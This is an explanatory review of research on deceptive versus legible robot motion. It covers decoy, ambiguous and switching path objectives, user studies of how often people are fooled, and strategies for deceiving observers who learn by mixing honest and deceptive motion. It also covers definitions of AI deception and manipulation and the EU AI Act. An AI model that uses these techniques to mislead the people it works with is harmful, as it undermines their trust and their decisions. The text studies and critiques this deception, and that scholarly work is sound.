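A legible planner makes the true goal as probable as possible to the observer. The deceptive planner looks for the path that makes it as improbable as possible:

minimise ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) dt

The path still has to end at the true goal. Unlike the legibility score, the formula doesn't give extra weight to the early part of the motion, so a second of deception counts the same whenever it comes. The planner again starts with the predictable path and improves it in small steps, but now each step pushes the hand towards the wrong bottle instead of away from it.

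With two candidate goals, making the true goal improbable is the same as making the other one probable. With more than two, the robot can choose what to suggest. Dragan and colleagues give three objectives. To convey a decoy, the planner picks one wrong goal and makes it as probable as possible throughout:

maximise ∫ P(decoy | path up to time t) dt

To switch between goals, it follows a schedule σ(t), which names the goal to suggest at each moment. They used a schedule that changed every quarter of the movement, from the wrong goal to the true one and back again:

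maximise ∫ P(σ(t) | path up to time t) dt

To stay ambiguous, it keeps the two goals as equally likely as it can:

minimise ∫ |P(true goal | path up to time t) − P(other goal | path up to time t)| dt

The earlier two-bottle example shows how these differ. The robot's hand starts at (0, 0), its target is the right-hand bottle at (3, 10), and the other bottle is at (−3, 10). The table gives the probability that the modelled observer assigns to the right-hand bottle on four simple paths, drawn by hand rather than optimised.

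| Path | A quarter of the way up | Halfway up | Three quarters of the way up | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 10.4 |
| Decoy, through (−2.5, 2.5) and (−4, 5) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 15.1 |
| Ambiguous, straight up to (0, 10), then right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.0 |
| Switching, through (−2, 2.5), (2, 5) and (−2, 7.5) | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 18.2 |

Halfway along the decoy path, the observer is 97% sure of the wrong bottle and will reach for it if they act on that belief. On the ambiguous path, the observer knows they have learned nothing about which bottle is the goal, so they have a reason to wait. If forced to guess, they will still be right half the time. The decoy is therefore the most effective of the three at lowering the probability the observer assigns to the true goal.

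Deceptive motion also takes more effort than legible motion. The legible path in the earlier example was 11% longer than the direct one, while its mirror image here is 44% longer, because the hand has to come all the way back. Dragan and colleagues point out that when there are two goals, the easier it is for the robot to be legible, the more effort it needs to deceive. If the bottles stood half as far apart, the ambiguous path would be only 14% longer than the direct one instead of 25%.

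### How people would do it

Before they built the planner, Dragan and colleagues asked six novices and a senior animation designer to draw deceptive paths for a dot with no face or eyes. Across 11 scenes, the goals were moved closer, further apart or one behind the other, and the last scenes had three goals instead of two. All the novices drew a straight line when first asked for an ordinary path, as the observer model assumes.

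In the scenes with two goals, 67% of the novices' deceptive paths exaggerated towards the wrong goal. Most of these went over the top of it, often circling it first, which some novices described as hovering. Another 7% went straight to the wrong goal without exaggerating, 14% switched between the goals, and about 5% stayed ambiguous. The rest did something else, such as moving as if the robot were broken. The novices often changed strategy from scene to scene, but their comments suggest they did so to try something new, not because they thought the scene required it.

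The animator first moved the dot sideways into line with the wrong goal, then moved it towards that goal and turned it away just before it arrived. He also drew a path that stayed ambiguous and then wavered between the goals, but he considered it less deceptive because the observer would believe in the wrong goal for less time and with less confidence. Under the model, a decoy path is more deceptive for the same reason.

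### Do the paths fool anyone?

In the next study, 234 people online each watched part of one video and said which of two goals they thought the dot was heading for. The dot followed a novice's hovering path, the animator's path, the planner's decoy path or a direct path. The video stopped near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. Each of the three deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the direct one (p < .0001).

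The planner's path was weakest at the end, when 65% of viewers had worked out the true goal. The planner smooths its paths, so its dot can't turn as sharply as the animator's and has to start turning back earlier. The novice's path fooled people the longest, and viewers used the word "hover" unprompted. The paper describes the planner as almost equivalent to the animator, but the test for equivalence narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = .07).

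Dragan and colleagues then compared the three objectives, using answers from 313 people across six stopping points. The decoy path misled the most people, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching path. All the differences were significant (p < .0001).

People's comments did not always fit the model. Many who watched the ambiguous path were unsure, as intended, but a surprisingly large number were very confident about which goal the dot was going to, although it was moving up the middle. Ambiguous motion can therefore also produce false confidence. Some people who watched the switching path judged it by the side on which the dot had spent more time. The observer model can't take that time into account, because its belief depends only on where the robot is now.

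### From a dot to an arm

The planner also worked for a seven-jointed robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. In a study with 120 people recruited online, its deceptive reach misled viewers far more often than a direct reach did (p < .0001). Viewers who were fooled reasoned about efficiency, which is how the planner models viewers. One wrote that the first movement to the left "seemed like an inefficient motion" for a robot reaching for the other bottle.

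Some kept that belief even after the arm started moving the other way. One decided that it was still going for the first bottle and was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening". A few people guessed correctly from the start, but only because they misunderstood how the arm could swing.

To see whether people deceive the way the robot does, the team recorded six other people reaching for objects on a table. Three exaggerated their reach towards the wrong object and changed direction just before they got there, much as the robot had. One lined up their hand with the wrong object first, like the animator, and one used their torso more than their arm. The sixth reached for the wrong object in an ordinary way, and explained that exaggerating would make an opponent suspicious. This person planned for an observer who knows about signals, and the robot's planner doesn't account for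 such an observer.

### People who didn't believe the robot meant it

Twelve people then played a game against the real robot. They had to guess which of two bottles it was about to take, then grab that bottle first. Faster grabs earned higher scores. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Before and after the deceptive round, the players rated the robot from 1 to 7 on four qualities.

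Seven of the 12 players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, so the robot itself had not reasoned about what they would believe. The remaining three thought the arm had to move that way, one of them because "it had to stretch its arm out". The robot could have reached directly, and these players had watched it do so during practice, though the team had since moved the bottles slightly.

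| Rating | Change after the deceptive round | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Skill as an opponent | Higher | < .001 |
| Trustworthiness | Lower | < .01 |
| How engaging the robot is | Higher | .032 |
| Intelligence | Higher, by 0.75 points | .11 |

Only the changes in skill and trustworthiness remain significant after a correction for testing several ratings at once. The paper's closing discussion says that deception significantly increased ratings of intelligence, but its own result doesn't support that.

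Ratings tended to change more among players who thought the deception was intentional, although the groups of seven and five are too small to establish this. One player who thought it was intentional trusted the robot as much as before because it hadn't broken any rules. Others agreed that it had played fairly but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them. No group played a third round against an honest robot, so the study can't separate the effect of deception from that of playing another round and perhaps losing it.

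### Deceiving the same person repeatedly

A decoy works because the observer assumes the robot is going where it appears to be going. If there are only two goals and the observer realises that the robot always heads for the wrong one first, they can infer that the other is the true goal. The deceptive path then reveals the robot's goal as early as a legible one would.

Dragan and colleagues treat repeated deception as a game. In each round, the robot's motion suggests either the right goal or the wrong one, and the observer either believes the motion or assumes it is deceptive. If the robot deceives with probability p, an observer who always believes it will be right with probability 1 − p, and one who always assumes deception will be right with probability p. The robot does best against an observer who has learned its habits by setting p to one half, because either response is then right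 only half the time. Honest motion is part of this strategy because it gives people a reason to keep believing the robot.

In the study, 51 people each watched the dot in six scenes. They guessed its goal halfway through, then saw where it went. One group always saw the dot move as if toward the decoy, and another always saw it take an ambiguous path. The third group saw it move as if toward the decoy in the first round, then saw a mix of decoy and legible paths.

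In the first round, the decoy fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the constant decoy had lost much of its effect and misled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous path did (p < .01). Over all six rounds, the mixture misled people most often, and the ambiguous path fooled about half.

The advantage of the mixture is less certain than it looks from the printed p-values. The degrees of freedom (2 and 295) fit a test that treats about 300 answers as if each came from a different person. The random draw also produced decoys in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and legible paths in rounds 3 and 5. Anyone who believed the motion each time would therefore have been wrong in four of the six rounds. Dragan and colleagues expect the mixture to do no better than ambiguity over a much longer series.

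### Deception that nobody planned

The calculation that plans deceptive motion can also detect accidental deception in ordinary motion, and Dragan and colleagues suggest using it to prevent such deception. Suppose a planner that ignores observers moves the hand around a kettle to reach the right-hand bottle, and the hand passes through (−1, 4). The observer model gives that bottle a probability of only 0.29 there. The robot could detect this before it moved and look for a path around the other side of the kettle.

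In the tea study with HERB, Dragan and colleagues deliberately used the least legible of their functional paths to emphasise cases where functional motion is accidentally deceptive. A check of this kind would have rejected that path. One participant said that the robot "tricked me", and another thought it was "playing on purpose". One person was less confident even on the orders where only one cup was left.

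In the bottle game, some people mistook planned deception for a mechanical necessity, while in the tea task some mistook an accident for a trick. How deliberate a movement looks is evidently a poor guide to how the robot planned it.

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, call a step truthful if the real goal is more probable than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. They applied this definition to 50 routes on maps from video games, each with several candidate goals. Halfway through the part of the route where deception was possible, 40% of the ordinary shortest paths were still deceptive. Nobody had designed those paths to mislead, so accidental deception in this broad sense may be common.

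A robot should check every step, not just the average score, because a path that is misleading at first and very clear later can have an acceptable average. Errors in the observer model can also make the check wrong. For example, if the cost function leaves out a kettle that everyone can see, the robot may reject a detour around it that would have misled nobody.

### How long can a path stay deceptive?

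Masters and Sardina mainly wanted to know how close an agent can get to its goal before the observer works out where it is going. The last deceptive point, as they call it, is the last step at which the true goal doesn't look more likely to the observer than every other possible goal. To compare paths of different lengths, they measure how much of the necessary distance the agent has covered by that point, so circling doesn't improve the result.

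Their observer model also depends only on where the agent starts and where it is now, which leads to a simple limit. Let a be the shortest distance from the start to the true goal, b the shortest distance from the start to another goal, and c the distance between the two goals. On the shortest route between the goals, the observer considers them equally likely at this distance from the true one:

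β = (c + a − b) / 2

The smallest β over all the other goals gives a radius around the true goal within which no step can be deceptive. In the two-bottle example, a and b are equal and c is 6, so β is 3. The hand can therefore keep a modelled observer undecided until it is three units from the right-hand bottle, as the ambiguous path in the earlier table does.

The simplest strategy is to go to the wrong goal first and then on to the true one. On the 50 game-map problems, this kept every path deceptive for as long as possible, but the paths were 74% longer than the shortest ones on average. A search that rejected every truthful step achieved the same deception with paths only 15% longer. Calculating these paths took thousands of times as long as calculating the shortest ones, although much of that work could be done once for each map.

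Masters and Sardina assume an observer who doesn't expect deception. They note that a person who sees the agent reach the wrong goal and keep going will rule that goal out at once, while the modelled observer stays deceived for some time. Their experiments used only the modelled observer.

### Deceiving under uncertainty

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, extend deceptive planning to agents that can't be sure how their actions will turn out. Their planner uses linear programming, which, unlike the gradient method, always finds the best solution to the problem as they state it. For a decoy, the cost of being in a place is

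1 + P(true goal) − P(most likely other goal)

This cost is zero when the observer is certain of a wrong goal. The planner minimises the total cost while still reaching the true goal with the highest possible probability.

A separate parameter sets how efficiently the observer expects the agent to move. If they expect perfect efficiency, even a small deviation from the shortest routes misleads them. If they expect a little less, the agent has to go closer to the decoy to mislead them as much. If they expect random movement, they can't infer anything from what the agent does, so the planner can't deceive them and takes the shortest path.

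Savas and colleagues tested their planner in two online studies. In one, 320 people saw part of a path through a grid with obstacles and two goals. Their planner misled people ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as Dragan and colleagues' gradient method. The simple rule of visiting the decoy first also did significantly better than the gradient method. The paper's main test statistics for this study have the other study's degrees of freedom, which suggests a copying error, but its pairwise comparisons support the ranking.

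The other study had 240 people and four goals. The new planner misled significantly more people than the rule of visiting the nearest decoy first, but this was a weak comparison because the rule's path in this scene was the same as the shortest path. People's first guesses were wrong about equally often with the new planner and the gradient method. However, people who guessed wrong at first were less likely to name the true goal on their second guess with the new planner than with the gradient method.

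Savas and colleagues also planned routes through Manhattan using real data on traffic speeds. When the agent had to arrive within 40 minutes with a probability of at least 80%, it first headed towards the decoy. When it had only 30 minutes, it took the shortest route because it had no time for deception.

### Observers who learn or fight back

Two planners from 2025 let the observer act. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models a defender who knows that an attacker may be deceptive and must decide where to send resources. In equilibrium, the attacker randomly mixes shortest and longer paths, for much the same reason that Dragan's robot mixed honest and deceptive ones. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) considers observers who can interfere with the agent's surroundings, which earlier planners had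 ruled out. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) returns to an observer who only watches and expects the shortest path, but plans for several agents at once.

In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study the problem from the six-round experiment on a larger scale. Their observer is a neural network that sees about half of each trip, guesses which of five goals the agent is heading for, and then learns from the full path and the true goal. Over 400 trips, methods with a fixed style of deception became steadily less effective. An agent that adjusted its behaviour after each trip also fell behind, because it was always responding to what the observer had already learned.

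Their own method adds a second adjustment after every two trips. It changes the behaviour from which the agent starts adapting, so that it will do well against the observer expected after more learning. This kept the probability of the true goal lower than the other methods did, with slightly longer paths. But in a test where pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the agent, they still caught it more often as the observer learned, though the catch rate rose more slowly than with the other methods. The agent also saw the observer's probabilities after every trip, which a real agent rarely would. All the observers were simulated.

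### Proposed uses and the cost in trust

Researchers propose deceptive motion mostly for settings where someone competes with the robot or threatens it. Dragan and colleagues mention sport, games and military uses. Masters and Sardina describe a convoy hiding a VIP's destination from an assassin, and note that some researchers prefer to call such planning privacy protection. Savas and colleagues suggest that a delivery drone could protect itself from attack by hiding its destination, and Cao and colleagues give the example of trucks carrying cash.

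Physical therapy is different because the robot deceives the person it is supposed to help. Dragan and colleagues cite work on tricking patients into exerting more force than they otherwise would, but did not test this use themselves.

The largest of these studies to measure trust used deception to entertain. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built an arm that imitates street vendors who tease customers by whisking an ice cream out of reach. It held a fake cone on a 55-centimetre rod, tracked the customer's hand and dodged it with five tricks before handing over the cone. The robot didn't use a model of what the customer believed. The team recruited 91 people, told them only that the study was about handovers, and recorded data from 90. Each person had one straight handover and one deceptive one, in random order.

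People found the deceptive handover more enjoyable and engaging and rated the robot as more competent, but they trusted it less and felt less safe. Deception may not be the only reason for this drop in trust and safety, because the tricks also made the handover longer and harder, and people felt less competent themselves. Each person met the robot for one session of about half an hour, so the study doesn't show whether trust recovers once people are used to the trick, or whether they would trust the same arm less when it handed them something they needed.

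## When does shaping an observer's belief inform, and when does it mislead?

A legible reach and a decoy reach come from the same calculation, so the mathematics doesn't determine which one is honest. Many cases fall between informing and misleading. For example, a robot can point you to the right bottle but make you more confident in that choice than you should be, or leave you with a wrong idea of how heavy the bottle is. People who define deception and manipulation by machines disagree on whether the machine has to intend the false belief and whether the person has to end up worse off.

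### Does deception need an intention?

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher counts a robot as deceptive if it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it and this serves an ulterior end. The end may be the robot's own or that of someone behind it, such as the manufacturer. Movements can be signals, as sentences can.

Danaher sorts deceptions by their subject. In external state deception, the robot gives a false impression of the world outside itself, for example by lifting an empty kettle slowly to make it look full. In superficial state deception, the robot seems to have an ability or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability or inner state that it has, for example by turning its eyes away from you while a concealed camera keeps recording. A decoy reach suggests an intention the robot doesn't have and conceals its real one,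 while an ambiguous reach only conceals the real intention.

Danaher thinks that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. Behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, so a robot that consistently acts as if it cares about you doesn't deceive you merely by being a robot. The decoy fails Danaher's standard of consistency, because the hand heads for the left bottle and then takes the right one. An engineer can also read the robot's goal off the planner, so the goal isn't a mysterious inner state.

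Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot deceives if its appearance or behaviour creates a false belief, whatever its designers intended. The viceroy butterfly escapes birds because it resembles the inedible monarch, although it intends nothing. Some people with dementia take their therapy dolls for real babies and give up their beds for them, although the toymakers never meant this to happen. Sharkey and Sharkey judge whether deception is wrong by its likely impact. They are responding to Sorell and Draper, who say deception requires an intention to create the false belief and object to it only when the deceiver is manipulating someone for selfish ends.

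A robot arm going around a kettle may seem for a moment to be heading for the wrong bottle. Sorell and Draper could call this an accident, while Sharkey and Sharkey could call it a deception that the designers should have foreseen. Sharkey and Sharkey's view suits motion planning, because a robot with an observer model can check for such misreadings before it moves. But when five people described how they expected HERB to reach, they gave five different answers, so almost any reach could give somebody a false belief. If we call every misreading deception, we cannot use the word to distinguish careless designers from unlucky ones.

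Ward and colleagues offer a definition precise enough for a program to check. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim φ if three conditions hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes φ, and φ is false.
- S does not believe φ.

The definitions of belief and intention here both depend on behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as though φ were true and would have acted differently had T seen that φ was false. S intends an outcome if S would have been content to act differently had that outcome been certain whatever S did.

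In their example, a defender has a 90% chance of being strong. It gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 more for doing what suits it, which is to retreat if weak and stand firm if strong. The enemy attacks only if the defender retreats, so a weak defender earns 2 points by standing firm and 1 by retreating. If the enemy were certain not to attack, retreating would earn 3. The weak defender therefore stands firm only to prevent the attack, which makes the bluff intentional. It is also deceptive, because the enemy wrongly takes the defender for strong. The decoy reach meets the same conditions. If the person were certain to grab the wrong bottle anyway, the robot would not take the detour.

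Sahbane and colleagues also compared two ways of training an agent not to deceive. The first removed the agent's influence on the other player's decision during training, so that it had nothing to gain by bluffing. This worked in the defender game, but the agent learned nothing in a second game, where it could score only by influencing the other player's bet. The second method, called shielding, checked each new strategy for deception and kept only those that passed. It preserved honest signalling in both games. These are toy games with one move per player, and the check covers every possible situation, so it might not be practical for a robot in a kitchen. For legible motion, the comparison shows the problem with a rule against influencing people's beliefs, which would forbid the helpful reach as well as the decoy.

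### Manipulation and the law

Manipulation is broader than deception and needn't involve a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four marks of manipulation. The system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On one definition the paper discusses, the influence is harmful if the person would have been better off without it.

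The legible planner and the deceptive one both score movements by their effect on the observer's belief and search for the movement with the best score, so incentive and intent don't distinguish them. Covertness doesn't distinguish them cleanly either, since some people in the tea study described the legible reach as "direct" and apparently hadn't noticed a signal. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

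Harm is a better way to distinguish informing from misleading, though whether an action counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues point out that if any change from a person's initial state counts as harm, a news service harms its readers by informing them. For a robot arm reaching for a bottle, a natural comparison is a direct reach for the same bottle. A legible reach usually leaves people better off than a direct one would, while a decoy leaves them worse off.

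The European Union's AI Act also makes harm a condition. Article 5(1)(a), in *Chapter II*, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under certain conditions. The system must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the act's preamble, mentions sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests.

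Lawmakers widened the clause to cover systems that cause the distortion without aiming at it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This brings the law closer to Sharkey and Sharkey's view, but the word "purposefully" still applies to the technique. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* suggests interpreting that word using the same notion of intent as Carroll and colleagues, so a system could meet that requirement without reasoning as a human does.

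The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for reading the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans took effect in February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. A decoy that makes someone lose a few seconds over a bottle is very unlikely to break this law, so a designer who wants to avoid misleading people needs a stricter standard.

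### The case for benign deception

Some ethicists think robots should be able to deceive. Isaac and Bridewell, whose account of deception Danaher builds on, accept it whenever it serves a greater good, which for them includes getting along smoothly with people. Danaher gives the example of someone who hides Jews in their basement and lies about it to the Nazi authorities. Most people would call the liar a hero, and might want an ethical robot to lie too. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* raises the harder case of a robot that deceives a patient with dementia to help the patient survive, and leaves open whether that is acceptable. Even Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that placebos and white lies can help the person deceived, and cite evidence that robot pets such as Paro, a furry seal, improve the well-being of vulnerable users.

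The case for deception is strongest when it serves the deceived person and honesty would not. A robot arm that shares a table with a person will rarely meet both conditions, because showing its goal usually helps the person more than hiding it would. Deception also undermines legible motion, which works only if people take the robot's movements at face value, because each decoy they discover gives them a reason not to.

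Where deception does help, the person may be able to agree to it first. Carroll and colleagues note that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. A physiotherapy patient could agree that the robot may understate how hard they are pushing. The robot would still mislead them about the force, but they would know that it might. A patient with advanced dementia, however, may be unable to consent.

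Danaher holds companion and care robots to a stricter standard. If a robot behaves like a friend but hides what it is doing against your interests, he calls this betrayal and thinks a greater good shouldn't excuse it so easily. He doesn't extend this to self-driving cars or robot baristas, which people have a more businesslike relationship with.

Together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask about a movement that a robot plans for its effect on an observer. Is the belief it conveys true? Is the observer's confidence in that belief justified? What else does the movement lead the observer to believe? And whose interests does the observer's response serve?

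### Is the belief true?

Truth is the easiest of these to check, because the planner stores the robot's goal. This check immediately rules out the decoy. It has to compare the observer's belief with the robot's plan at the time, not with what happens later. If somebody knocks over the right-hand bottle halfway through the reach and the robot takes the left one instead, the earlier swing to the right still correctly indicated the robot's goal at that point.

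A true message can mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened.

Motion can also withhold information without conveying anything false, as an ambiguous reach does. A robot has no general duty to reveal which bottle it will pick up, so this isn't always objectionable. It becomes more serious if people have learned to expect signals from the robot, because they may then think the absence of a signal means something.

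### Is the confidence justified?

Suppose you are working beside the arm and can start your part of the job as soon as you guess its goal. Starting early saves you 2 seconds if you are right and costs you 6 if you are wrong, because you have to put everything back. If p is the chance that your guess is right, the average gain from starting early is

2p − 6(1 − p) = 8p − 6 seconds

This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so you should wait unless you are more than 75% sure.

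Now suppose the robot has set off for the right-hand bottle but may still change its goal, perhaps because another order is about to come in. It has a 70% chance of keeping its goal, so you would do better to wait. If its motion makes you 97% sure that it will take that bottle, you will start, expecting to gain an average of 1.76 seconds, but you will lose an average of 0.4 seconds (8 × 0.70 − 6 = −0.4).

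Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't suit this case, because it treats belief as all or nothing. Your belief is true seven times out of ten, and in those cases nobody has deceived you. You were misled because you were 97% confident in a belief that had a 70% chance of being true. If your belief had been calibrated, meaning that your confidence matched the real chance of its being true, you would have kept waiting.

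The legibility score rewards this overconfidence. A probability of 0.97 for the current goal always scores higher than 0.70, because the formula has no term for the chance that the goal will change. The planner would still exaggerate if the score were averaged over both outcomes. At a moment when the observer is 97% sure, the average would be 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.69, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 when the observer is 70% sure.

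A logarithmic score would fix it. If q is the real chance that the robot keeps its goal and P is the observer's probability for that goal, the planner could maximise

q · log P + (1 − q) · log(1 − P)

which is highest when P equals q. For q = 0.7, using natural logarithms, the score is −0.61 if the observer is 70% sure, −0.69 if they are 50% sure and −1.07 if they are 97% sure. By this measure, the overconfident observer is worse off than one who has learned nothing. This is an illustration, not a tested planner, but it shows that the fault lies in the score and not in the idea of planning for an observer.

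A robot can show the right amount of doubt without moving much farther. In the earlier two-bottle scene, the model assigns the right-hand bottle a probability of 70% if the hand is about 0.8 units to the right of the centre line halfway up. At that height, the direct path is 1.5 units to the right of the line and the exaggerated path is 4. A reach through the 70% point is less than 1% longer than the direct reach.

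If the robot is certain to keep its goal, the same reasoning favours exaggeration. A quarter of the way up the direct path, the modelled observer is only 64% sure of the goal, even though it is settled, so they wait and lose the 2 seconds they could have saved. By correcting this, exaggeration can make people's confidence more accurate as well as higher.

One objection to demanding calibration is that a robot rarely knows q exactly, and people don't turn motion into probabilities as neatly as the model does. Another is that some overconfidence is harmless. If q were 80%, you should start whether the motion had made you 80% sure or 97% sure. But the robot usually doesn't know how much you would lose by guessing wrong. If a wrong guess lost you 20 seconds instead of 6, you would need to be 91% sure before starting, and motion that made you 97% sure would lead you to start when you shouldn't.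 If your confidence is accurate, you can weigh the risk yourself.

The robot can also close the gap by raising q instead of lowering P. To do this, it sticks to the goal it has signalled unless it has a strong reason to change.

### Showing doubt as well as a goal

*Legible Shared Autonomy* aims to show the robot's confidence as well as the goal it has inferred. The robot's share of control starts to rise only above 60% confidence. Close to the goal, its share is 50% at 70% confidence and 77% at 97% confidence, so the robot pulls less hard when it is less confident.

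In its own contribution, however, the robot exaggerates its motion towards the most probable goal just as strongly at 51% confidence as at 99%. If the person lets go of the stick, the arm makes that movement in full. The design could scale the exaggeration by the robot's confidence as well. People in the experiments reported which target they thought the robot had inferred, not how sure it seemed, so the results don't show whether people interpret a weaker pull as doubt.

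A robot could instead use its path to show its goal and its speed to show its confidence. When Dragan and colleagues asked people to draw deceptive paths, some participants said that fast movement looks deliberate and slow movement looks unsure, because people walk quickly when they know where they are going and tend to meander when they are lost. Slowing down to express doubt would make the robot take longer to reach its goal.

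The robot's path can't show that it hasn't decided, because a hand near the centre line might belong to an undecided robot or to one that has decided and isn't signalling. A light or a screen could show this directly, which matters if you want to influence the choice while it is still open. But *Legible Shared Autonomy* points out that displays need extra hardware and draw attention away from the task.

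### What else does the motion make people believe?

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2017), Zhou and colleagues kept a robot arm's path the same and varied only its timing. The timing affected how confident the robot seemed, how natural its motion looked and how heavy people thought the object in its hand was. The team then built mathematical models of these inferences, which correlated strongly with people's answers.

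One change in timing can therefore convey several things. A robot that slows down to express doubt may make a light cup look heavy, and the person who takes the cup may brace for the wrong weight. Exaggeration can have a similar side effect. In the tea study, every reach took the same time, so the hand moved faster along the longer, legible path, which may have made the robot look more confident as well as clearer.

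Motion can also correct what people believe about a robot's abilities. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), Kwon, Huang and Dragan planned movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't do it. The planner searches for the movement most similar to a successful one within the robot's physical limits. For example, an arm that can't lift a box might grip it and strain upwards instead of standing still. Their user study supported the claim that people understood the task and the reason for the failure. People also viewed the robot more favourably and were more willing to work with it.

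Such an attempt is a performance, since the robot has already computed that it will fail. But the beliefs it conveys are true, and it helps keep people from overestimating the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey consider overestimation one of the main risks of deception in robotics. For instance, they ask whether a robot looking after a child could tell if the child was picking up scissors for a craft project or to put them in a toaster.

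Legible motion might lead people to overestimate a robot's abilities. If an arm swings out in a way that shows you which bottle it is reaching for, you may assume that it has seen you and will stop if you get in the way. But a planner can produce the same swing for an imagined observer, even with no camera running. That mistaken assumption could be more dangerous than guessing the wrong bottle.

A movement might cause any number of beliefs, so it is more realistic for a designer to look for the ones people would act on, such as how heavy an object is or whether the robot will stop. User studies usually ask about the robot's goal, so they would also need open questions about what else people concluded.

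### Whose interests does the response serve?

Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the character in Rostand's play who writes love letters for a better-looking man to send. Suppose a robot waiter makes it obvious that it is bringing you a dessert you didn't order. You are right to believe the signal, but if its purpose is to make you too embarrassed to refuse the dessert, it serves the restaurant's interests.

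Knowing whose interests a movement serves doesn't tell us whether it misleads. An honest signal can serve the robot that gives it. A driver who pulls out early to show that she is going first does so for her own benefit, but other drivers are also better off knowing. A false signal can also serve the person it deceives, as defenders of benign deception point out. Knowing whose interests are served does help us judge how serious a misleading movement is and whether a truthful one is fair.

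### Does all exaggeration deceive?

Someone could object that even helpful exaggeration is deceptive, because it leads people to a true conclusion through their false assumption that the robot is moving efficiently.

One reply is to consider what happens if you explain the movement to the observer. If you tell them that the arm swings out to show which bottle it will pick up, they keep their conclusion. In the earlier example with three objects, knowing about the signal even raised the probability of the right-hand object from 71% to 98%. If you tell them that the arm heads for the wrong bottle first so that they will grab it, they abandon their conclusion, so the decoy works only when people don't know its purpose.

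Ward and colleagues' definition supports this reply. Under it, a person believes that the robot is efficient only if they would act differently if they learned it wasn't. Someone fetching the ingredients for the right-hand cup would keep fetching them, so they don't hold that belief in this sense. Danaher's definition also requires an ulterior purpose, but a legible reach has the purpose it appears to have, which is to show the goal.

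But people don't necessarily notice an open signal. Those in the tea study who apparently missed it could make other mistakes as a result. Someone who thinks HERB needs a wide approach might clear space beside every bottle, or misjudge where it is safe to stand when the robot reaches directly. A short explanation before people start work could prevent much of this.

### Five movements compared

The table applies the four questions to five movements.

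| Movement | Is the main belief true? | Is the confidence justified? | Possible side belief | Who benefits from the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated reach to the true goal | Yes | Yes, if the goal is settled | The arm needs a wide approach | Mainly the person |
| Car that pitches as if braking harder than it is | Yes, if the car will yield | Often too high | The car will stop sooner than it will | The car, if the pedestrian clears the road earlier |
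| Robot that commits to a side so that the person gives way | Yes | Yes, if it keeps to that side | The robot won't stop | Mainly the robot |
| Signal sent before the robot has decided | Not yet settled | No | The robot has decided | Mainly the robot |
| Decoy reach | No | No | The arm can't reach directly | The robot |

The exaggerated reach informs people as long as the goal is settled and the swing doesn't suggest a neighbouring object.

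The pedestrian needs to know how soon the car will stop as well as whether it will yield. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres from the crossing, and brakes at 1.5 m/s² while its suspension dips the nose as if it were braking at 3 m/s². A pedestrian who trusts the dip will expect the car to stop about 8 metres before the crossing, but if its braking doesn't change, it will reach the crossing at 31 km/h. If the car is programmed to yield, it will brake harder before then, so the pedestrian may still be right that it will yield. But a pedestrian who steps out early is relying on a safety margin that isn't there.

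A deeper dip could make pedestrians' estimates more accurate if they tend to underestimate gentle braking, so the designer needs to measure what deceleration people infer. The deeper dip is also the only one of the five movements that seems likely to cause significant harm in the AI Act's sense. It would still have to meet the act's other conditions, including the use of a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.

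A robot that takes one side of a corridor and stays there leads people to believe it will pass on that side, and makes the belief true by doing so. This isn't deception, even if the aim is to make people step aside. Carroll and colleagues would call it coercion rather than manipulation if the person understands what is happening but doesn't agree to it. Whether it is fair depends on how much the robot moves too. Geldenbott and Leung's proposed inconvenience budget, for example, limits how far the robot goes out of its way, but not how far the person does.

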